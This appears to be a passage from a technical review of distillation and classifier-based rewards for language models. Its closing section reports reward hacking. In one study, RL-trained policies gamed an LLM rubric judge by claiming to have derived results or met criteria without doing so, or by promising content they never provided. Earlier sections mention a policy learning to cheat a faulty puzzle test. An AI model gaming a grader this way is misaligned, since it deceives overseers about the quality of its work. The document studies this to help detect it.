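All of these figures assume that the classifier can recognize a correct answer. If it detects only style, every answer gets the same score once the policy uses S 90% of the time, so training stops changing the policy, which stays at 40% correct. Retraining the classifier prevents the policy from exaggerating the style, but it doesn't enable the classifier to recognize correct answers.

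A classifier that can only partly check answers rewards correctness weakly. Suppose it checks answers with 70% accuracy. The strong source's answers pass this check 62% of the time and the policy's 46% of the time, so passing adds 0.65 points to the reward. Since wrong answers sometimes pass and correct ones sometimes fail, a correct answer earns only 0.26 points more than a wrong one on average, compared with 1.79 for a perfect checker. The policy can also match the strong source's 62% pass rate without solving more questions, by learning to write wrong answers that pass 57% of the time.

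### Whether classifiers notice correctness

Program repair is a hard test for a source classifier because it is easy to tell whether an edit is small but hard to tell whether it is correct. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 22,000 faulty programs and human-written fixes for them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write fixes and retrained a classifier alongside it to tell its fixes from the human ones. The classifier started as a copy of the same model.

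With the classifier as the only reward, the policy learned to make small edits, as people do, but its fixes were no more likely to work. Damani and colleagues conclude that edit style is easier to imitate than correctness. They reason that if the classifier had learned to recognize working code, its reward would have raised the policy's accuracy, much as a reward from running the tests would. This result resembles the style-only case in the running example, even though they retrained the classifier throughout.

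Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% when the reward was the classifier's score multiplied by the test result, so that a fix that failed earned nothing. The edits stayed about as small as people's. A policy rewarded only for passing the tests reached similar accuracy but often rewrote the whole program. The classifier was therefore useful for style when the tests enforced correctness.

The classifier also helped when the test was faulty. In a number puzzle where the policy could earn the reward by cheating, it learned to cheat when trained on the test result alone. Adding the classifier raised the rate of true solutions from 20% to 60%, with very little cheating. It helped here because it rewards outputs that resemble the demonstrations, which contain no cheating.

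A source classifier can be accurate without improving the policy trained on its reward. In *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter policy controlled a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a plate. An early classifier learned within a few steps to distinguish a better model's movements from the policy's with about 99.8% accuracy. The policy succeeded in 26.2% of attempts before training and 25.4% after.

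Zhu and Wang later obtained much better results with larger training updates and a classifier given only the positions of the arm's eight joints. The policy got the object onto the plate in 76.6% of attempts, compared with 93.8% for the strong source, but the object was still there at the end in only 58.6% of attempts. In one recorded attempt by an earlier version of the policy, the arm placed the object correctly, then picked it up again and took it away. Joint positions don't include the position of the object, so the reward could not depend directly on whether the object stayed on the plate.

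The best evidence that a source classifier can teach correctness comes from tasks whose answers have almost no style. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained policies to multiply four-digit numbers, write arithmetic expressions in code, and derive a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure. A classifier compared the policy's final answers with correct reference answers, without access to the policy's reasoning. Training used no program to check answers. With a capable enough classifier and enough training, the policies became as accurate as those rewarded directly for correct answers.

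Multiplication shows why this works. The reference answer and the policy's answer are both single numbers, so a correct answer is identical to the reference and no classifier can separate them. When the policy is wrong, the classifier can improve only by detecting that the number doesn't fit the question. The task therefore starts where the running example arrives once the policy has matched the strong source's style.

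The size of the classifier and the length of training mattered a great deal. On the arithmetic expressions, a 32-billion-parameter classifier led to better results than direct rewards for correctness, but only after 4,000 training steps, more than the policies with direct rewards had received. In chat, Ye and colleagues found no benefit from a larger classifier. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter classifier with a 14-billion-parameter one changed a 7-billion-parameter policy's score from 50.8 to 50.5, and a larger classifier lowered a 3-billion-parameter policy's score by 1.1 points. One possible reason is that a larger model checks arithmetic better, but in open conversation it can also use its extra capacity to detect subtler traces of the source.

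Bou and colleagues hope that the contest works as a curriculum, in which the policy matches superficial features first and the classifier must then rely on deeper ones. They also trained a policy to write abstracts for medical research grants from the title alone. Scientists and language models found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those written by leading chatbots. The reward measures this resemblance, but a convincing abstract can still propose poor research.

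### Keeping the policy's earlier answers

A classifier retrained only on the policy's latest answers can lose the ability to detect mistakes that the policy has temporarily stopped making. Ma and colleagues give the example of a policy that switches from inventing facts to refusing unhelpfully. The classifier then learns mostly about refusals, and its scores may no longer deter the policy from inventing facts again.

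To fix this, they keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the strong source's answer and an answer from an earlier version of the policy. Half of every training batch for the classifier comes from this pool. The policy still learns only from its newest answers.

In the running example, suppose the policy uses S in 90% of its answers, but only 50% of the answers in the pool use it. S then appears in 70% of the policy answers given to the classifier, so it is still worth 1.35 points instead of zero. This discourages the policy from going back to its old style. But the reward for style also takes longer to disappear, and a policy already at the right level is still rewarded for overshooting. A small pool of recent answers limits these two problems, and Ma and colleagues' pool covers only about 16 training steps.

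They compared their method with standard adversarial distillation, again using GPT-5-Chat's answers, on one Qwen and one Llama model. Three language models judged the results on four sets of chat prompts. All 24 comparisons favored their method, by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points depending on the trained model and the judge. The judges scored the same answers, so the 24 results are far from independent, but the gain also appeared when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds.

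The same tables show a smaller benefit from the original method than Ye and colleagues reported. For the Qwen model, standard adversarial distillation beat plain imitation by 1.9, 0.5 or 0.1 points, depending on the judge. These runs were about half as long as Ye and colleagues', which may account for some of the difference.

Ma and colleagues also tracked how well the classifier recognized the policy's fresh answers. In one run with the standard method, its accuracy fell below 50% at six of 748 checks, meaning it scored most of the policy's answers above GPT-5-Chat's. With the pool, this happened once. Average accuracy was about 90% in both cases, so the policies remained easy to recognize for most of the training. In the running example, a classifier that could use only correctness would pick the strong source's answer in 70% of pairs. Real answers differ in more than one way, so the 90%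 could reflect remaining differences in style, quality, or both. All the evaluations were judged chat, so they do not show whether the extra points came with more correct answers.

### A reward model that first learns to tell policies apart

POLAR, a reward model from Dou and colleagues, learns to recognize sources as preparation for learning about quality. It is trained in two stages and, unlike a standard reward model, takes two answers at a time.

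In the first stage, a varied pool of language models answers many prompts. Each training example contains two answers from one model and a third from another. The reward model learns to give a higher score to the two answers from the same model. The training doesn't rank the models, so a pair of answers from a weak model scores as high as a pair from a strong one.

In the second stage, one model writes three answers to a prompt and people rank them. The reward model receives the best answer as a reference and learns to score the second-best above the worst. Since the same model wrote all three answers, identifying that model doesn't help the reward model tell which answer is better.

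When developers later train a policy, they supply a reference answer, written by a person or a strong model, for each prompt. The reward model scores the policy's answer by comparing it with the reference. Dou and colleagues tested how much each part contributes by training InternLM3-8B, an open chat model, with several versions of the reward model. The table gives the policy's average score on 20 benchmarks with each version.

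| What the reward model had | Reward model with 1.8 billion parameters | Reward model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Human rankings | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Human rankings, reference answers and first-stage training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Learning to tell policies apart added 3.2 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger one. But the quality signal comes from the human rankings and the choice of reference answers, because nothing in the first stage indicates which policy is better. The first stage probably teaches the reward model to detect differences between answers, which the second stage then connects to what people prefer.

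The reference answers may matter more than the table suggests. Given a good reference, the reward model can check whether the policy reached the same result. Training the policy to imitate the references left its average at 56.4, so they did not help simply as examples to copy. The main comparisons do not include a version with the first stage and the references but no human rankings, which would show how well rewarding resemblance to a good answer works without any human judgment.

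Versions of the reward model without the first stage predicted which answers people prefer about as well as the full model, but policies trained with them were much worse. Malik and colleagues found a similar gap between reward models' accuracy on fixed answers and the results of training with them.

### The strong source's own probabilities as the reward

A learned classifier can make mistakes, so the failures might disappear if the reward came directly from the strong source. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with on-policy distillation. Each token the policy writes gets a positive score if the strong source gives it a higher probability than the policy does, and a negative score otherwise.

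Two pairs of models had very different results. In the first, the strong source was JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the model used as the policy. In the second, the strong source was Qwen3-4B and the policy was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no chat training. The table shows each pair's results on problems from three years of AIME, a mathematics competition.

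| Model | Correct | Cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (strong source) | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its policy before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its policy after training | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (strong source) | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its policy before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its policy after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

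The first policy gained 16.2 points and nearly matched its strong source. To test whether it could now solve problems it couldn't solve before, Cui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem before and after training. The trained policy had a large advantage on a single attempt, but the advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. For every problem that only the trained policy had solved, they sampled another 768 answers from the original policy and checked the solutions by hand. In each case, either the original policy also found a valid solution or the trained policy's solution was invalid.

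The original policy could solve 73 of the problems, and the trained policy solved 65 of those. Training may have lost a few solutions, although the original policy also had more attempts at the disputed problems. The gain came from reliability, as the trained policy solved 91% of the solvable problems more often than before. This fits the theoretical limit that training can reinforce only answers the policy already writes. It also weakens the case that OLMo 3 acquired new abilities from size-labeled pairs, since 32 attempts may be too few to show what a model could do before training.

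The second policy became slightly more accurate, but almost all its answers reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and over a third were severely repetitive. Its strong source rarely reached the limit and was never severely repetitive. The training curves looked as smooth as in the successful run, so a developer watching them would have had no warning.

The fault was already visible before training. Cui and colleagues sorted the original policies' answers by their average score, computed from the strong source's probabilities. The highest-scoring answers from JustRL-1.5B were shorter and more often correct than the rest, but those from Qwen3-4B were longer, more repetitive and almost never correct. The pattern was similar when two larger Qwen3 models replaced the strong source, so a more capable source did not solve the problem.

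A model can give high scores to text it would almost never write, as a biased coin illustrates. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time and each sequence of 100 tosses is scored by its probability, all heads scores highest, because any tail makes a sequence less likely. Yet that sequence turns up only about once in five billion tries, and a typical one contains about 20 tails.

Repetitive text has the same property. Once a sentence has appeared five times in a row, a sixth appearance is very likely, even under a model that would never have started the loop. Suppose the strong source starts a loop in one answer out of 10,000 and the policy in one out of 100. Inside the loop, the strong source continues with probability 99.9% at each token and the policy with 99%. Starting the loop lowers the policy's score by 4.6 points, but 1,000 tokens of repetition add 9.0, for a total of 4.4. The policy's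 answers score below zero on average, because the expected log ratio on a policy's own answers is negative unless the two models agree exactly. The loop is therefore one of the policy's best-scoring answers, although the strong source writes a loop this long only once in about 27,000 answers.

In theory this is harmless, because at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy would write such loops as rarely as the strong source does. But the training method credits each token only for its own score, given the text the policy has already written. A looping answer contains one token that starts the loop and a thousand that continue it, so nearly all of its feedback reinforces continuing the loop. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism would explain why the policy's answers rarely ended once training had taken effect.

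Two remedies in the paper fit this explanation. When the researchers ignored answers that reached the length limit, the policy recovered, and its average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about 10% of its answers still contributed to training. Starting from a policy that had first learned by imitation worked better, averaging 16.4%, partly because that policy was stronger to begin with. It also seldom wrote loops, so training had few to reinforce.

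Probabilities can also mislead on answers that look normal. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, point out that a strong source may give a high probability to a plausible wrong solution and a low one to a correct solution that takes an unfamiliar route. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a 14-billion-parameter one as the strong source, and checked each answer for correctness. Training kept a correct answer only if the strong source gave it a higher probability than the smaller model did, and a wrong answer only if the strong source gave it a lower one. The average score on six benchmarks was 46.9, compared with 44.0 when training used the strong source's probabilities on every answer.

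## What models learn from imitating a stronger model's answers

Models can also learn from a strong source without any reward. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect the strong source's answers and train a student model to predict them one token at a time. Adversarial distillation begins with this kind of warm-up. Because this training doesn't reward high scores, the finished models show which of the strong source's qualities a student acquires most easily.

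### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and said these models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online and about 37,000 ChatGPT answers from other public sources. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 or 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

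About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. More data soon stopped improving the ratings, although the style kept getting closer to ChatGPT's. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough ceiling.

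| Feature of the answers | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

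Factual accuracy fell instead. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 17% to 10% and the 13-billion-parameter model from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores on MMLU and a programming test didn't improve either. In one example, the imitation model explains why one learning algorithm improves on another. Its answer follows ChatGPT's structure, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the explanation is completely wrong.

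Some of the drop on Natural Questions may reflect format more than lost knowledge. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, and a model trained on conversations tends to elaborate. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had generated in the style of the test, the two models' scores rose to 22% and 27%. That few pairs can hardly cover most of the facts in the test, so the models probably learned to state facts they already had. Format is a weaker explanation for the MMLU results, because each answer there is only a letter.

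The imitation models did learn one useful behavior from ChatGPT, which was to decline some requests, and this made their text less toxic. Safety is part of an answer's substance, but LLaMA needed no new knowledge to decline a request.

The study does not show a Goodhart failure, because the models were trained to reproduce ChatGPT's text, not to raise the crowd workers' ratings. A Goodhart failure like the one in the running example requires a style that is easy to acquire and a reward that favors it, and the study shows only that the style was easy to acquire. Gudibande and colleagues note that ChatGPT could also have supplied a reward for further training, but they did not try this.

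### Copying worked solutions

Later researchers got much better results by training models to imitate the long chains of thought that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write before they answer. In these, the reasoning model tries an approach, checks it and often goes back. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 of R1's responses. This raised its number of correct answers from 5 to 17 on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, where only the final answer counts.

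To find out what the student needed, the researchers made various changes to 4,618 correct responses from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The table shows the student's average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training responses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Replaced by responses with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
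| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| Reasoning steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Training on responses with wrong final answers still produced about three-quarters of the gain. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost, so chance may explain part of the loss. Disrupting the order of the steps did far more damage than putting errors in them.

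A student model can also learn the style of reasoning without the substance. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the reasoning steps from the training examples, the student wrote nine times as much as before training and used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often. Its average accuracy was 53.5%, slightly below its level before training. When they shuffled the steps instead, over 92% of the student's responses began by reconsidering or checking something, although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

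Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found that errors did even less harm. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, 22,222 of them correct and 25,778 wrong. Students from the Qwen and Llama families that saw only the wrong solutions improved 94.7% as much as students that saw only the correct ones. They improved even on the problems whose wrong solutions they had seen. One 4-billion-parameter student rose from 13.1% to 34.6% accuracy on its training problems, compared with 36.4% for a student that saw correct solutions. Its accuracy would have fallen if it had mainly memorized the wrong answers.

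A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps, since one arithmetic error is enough to make the answer wrong. The two sets probably also differ in difficulty, because a model's wrong solutions come mostly from problems that are hard for it. Training on harder problems may have offset some of the harm from the errors.

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) trained models on real reasoning and on synthetic reasoning built to reproduce its patterns, and got comparable results. Performance rose even when they altered the synthetic reasoning to lead to the wrong answer. They conclude that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns. But some of the patterns they call style may improve the reasoning itself, since going back to check a step can correct the final answer.

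The steps may not even need to mean anything. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) describes transformers trained from scratch on the intermediate steps of a formal problem solver. Models trained on steps unrelated to their problem did about as well as models trained on correct ones. Pretraining could explain why, in the last row of the table above, steps from other problems instead left the student worse off than no training. Qwen had already learned from ordinary text what such steps mean, so misplaced ones could mislead it. A model trained from scratch might use the extra tokens only as room for computation.

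### Whether the text shows the work

ChatGPT's answer to a factual question states the fact but doesn't show how the model retrieved it. A student model that doesn't know the fact can learn only that fact and ChatGPT's way of presenting it. A worked solution also shows how to reach the answer, so a student that can carry out each step may learn to combine the steps on new problems.

Correct solutions can harm a student model trained on them if they don't derive the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared solutions a model wrote when it could see the correct answer with solutions written when it couldn't, under otherwise identical conditions. The student trained on the first kind scored 16.2 points lower on a set of 500 MATH problems. Most of the drop came from solutions that stated the answer early instead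 of deriving it, which a filter for correct answers can't catch. Telling the model writing the solutions to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

DeepSeek's own distilled models also gain more on some tasks than on others. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six models distilled from R1 with ordinary chat models of the same families and sizes. On syllogisms, where a model can write out every inference, the distilled models averaged 96.4% accuracy and the chat models 83.9%. On everyday judgments about cause and effect, the averages were 67.1% and 64.8%.

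### Whether the student already has the knowledge

A student also has to be able to follow the stronger model's solutions. Yu and colleagues picked 444 problems that an 8-billion-parameter student had solved in at least seven of eight attempts, and trained it on many solutions to each. Its accuracy on other mathematics tests rose about as much as after training on 3,000 random problems. They conclude that distillation mainly teaches a student to organize what it already knows.

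Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, let Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt each training problem 256 times, discarded the problems it never solved, and trained it on a stronger model's correct solutions to the rest. Accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 60% to 68%. But when both versions had up to 256 attempts per problem, the trained version solved no more problems than the original. It never solved seven of the 18 problems that the original had solved between one and four times. Cui and colleagues' successful run of on-policy distillation likewise made a policy more reliable without clearly enabling it to solve new problems.

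DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size did gain new abilities. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 70.0% of AIME 2025, compared with 56.7% for the original Qwen model. Kim and colleagues attribute this to new knowledge in its 800,000 training responses. They trained their own student on at most 30,000 responses, from a different strong source, so the comparison can't separate the effect of new knowledge from that of more training. It does suggest that the limits of small-scale imitation need not apply at a much larger scale.

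Factual accuracy remains a weakness of models trained by imitation. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that scores fell sharply on at least one test of factual questions when models learned to reason only by imitation. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also found that models distilled from R1 gave more untruthful answers. These findings resemble the 2023 results, but imitation can't be the whole cause, because models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone were also more prone to such errors.

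A student model may learn less from a stronger model's solution to a problem than from its own, even if it can already solve the problem. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on three sets of solutions to about 34,000 problems it had already solved. The table gives each set's average score from a reward model and the student's average accuracy on five tests under two training methods.

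| Who wrote the solutions | Reward model's score | Accuracy, standard fine-tuning | Accuracy, dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| The student, edited by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 19.6% | 34.1% |
| The student | 1.47 | 22.7% | 37.1% |

Under dynamic fine-tuning, the accuracies ranked in the reverse order of the reward model's scores. But this method gives less weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability, so it favors text that resembles the student's own. Under standard fine-tuning, training on GPT-5.2's solutions worked slightly better than training on the student's. With both methods, the reward model's score poorly predicted how much the student would learn. When Qian and colleagues had another strong model repair the student's reasoning while keeping its way of writing, the student benefited from the repairs.

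### Right answers with worse reasoning

Imitating a stronger model can make a student model's answers more accurate while making its reasoning worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked individual steps in medical reasoning before and after a student imitated a stronger model. Accuracy improved, but the share of steps with errors rose by at least 15 percentage points in every kind of reasoning the paper examined, and it rose most in the steps most important to diagnosis. A doctor who reads the explanation to decide whether to trust the diagnosis could be worse off with the more accurate model.

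*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measured a similar gap on school mathematics problems, where a program can check every step. The share of correct answers with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 7.5% on those with 20 and 31.6% on those with 23. Training on clean reasoning still improved accuracy, so reasoning can help a model reach the answer without being valid throughout.

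The distilled models in Hu and colleagues' study also copied how much R1 writes overall without learning when to write more. The length of R1's reasoning had a correlation of 0.64 with how long people took on the same problems, compared with 0.53 for the study's ordinary chat models and only 0.34 for the distilled models. Human reaction times are an imperfect standard, since different problems may be hard for a model, but the distilled models also distributed their effort across problems differently from R1. In the worst cases that *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes, small student models repeat themselves or keep rechecking until they reach the length limit, and never give an answer.

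### When optimization follows imitation

All these students learned by imitation alone, but *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added a reward. Each question in the October study came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. For a question about the pH of water, for example, one criterion was stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature. A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

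The policies were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they learned from Qwen2.5-32B, which, unlike the policies, had access to the rubric. In one version, the policy imitated the 32B model's complete answers. In the other, it learned from the 32B model's token probabilities through on-policy distillation. Both versions then trained against the same judge.

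After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, the researchers searched the answers for phrases that mentioned the rubric or praised the answer's own correctness, structure or length. The same judge then regraded the answers that contained such phrases, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Answers with such phrases | Original score | Score after regrading |
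|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One question required deriving a formula in statistical physics. The policy that had imitated complete answers produced a response claiming to have derived the result, labeled each section clearly and met the rubric criteria. This response received full marks, while the other policy's response, which gave actual formulas, scored 0.648. Claiming to have derived a formula is far easier than deriving it, so the claim fails Spence's condition for an informative signal. In 41.2% of the first policy's groups of eight answers to a single question, all eight received full marks, so the rubric score no longer favored the better answers in those groups.

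The size of the drop depends partly on the grading method. The stricter grading applied only to answers with the suspicious phrases, which made up three-quarters of one policy's answers and hardly any of the other's. If the new instructions also made the judge stricter about ordinary flaws, they would have lowered the first policy's score much more. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded every answer strictly on a separate set of questions. It gave the 3-billion-parameter policy 0.606 after imitation alone and 0.682 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.735 for the version that began with on-policy distillation. These scores may come from a different point in training, but they suggest that reinforcement learning also improved the content, though by much less than the original judge's scores implied.

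The policy may have picked up the habit of claiming compliance from the strong source. The strong source was told to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that its answers may have included claims of compliance alongside real content. If the policy learned to imitate those claims, reinforcement learning could then have amplified them. Counting the claims in the strong source's answers, and in the policy's answers just before reinforcement learning, would test this.

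In a second run, the strong source's instructions asked for a complete answer and no longer mentioned maximizing the score. After reinforcement learning, the policy began to write outlines that told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" without providing one. A search for such directions to the reader flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Changing the instructions replaced one exploit with another, which suggests that the judge's tendency to give credit for promised but missing content mattered at least as much as how the strong source was instructed.

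Comparing the two versions shows that the form of imitation can affect which of a judge's weaknesses a policy later exploits. It doesn't show which difference between the versions was responsible, because imitating complete answers also made the policy's output less varied, and some training settings differed. It also doesn't show that the policy was exploiting a source cue, because the judge scored answers against a rubric rather than on their resemblance to the strong source.

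Regrading answers from before and after training can reveal that a score no longer tracks the content it was supposed to measure. Showing that a particular feature is responsible requires varying the reward. Researchers could train the same imitating policy twice, once with the original judge and once with a judge that gives no credit for claims. If the claims spread only under the original judge, the reward caused it. Wang, Shi and colleagues used the same judge to train both versions and left stronger ones for future work.
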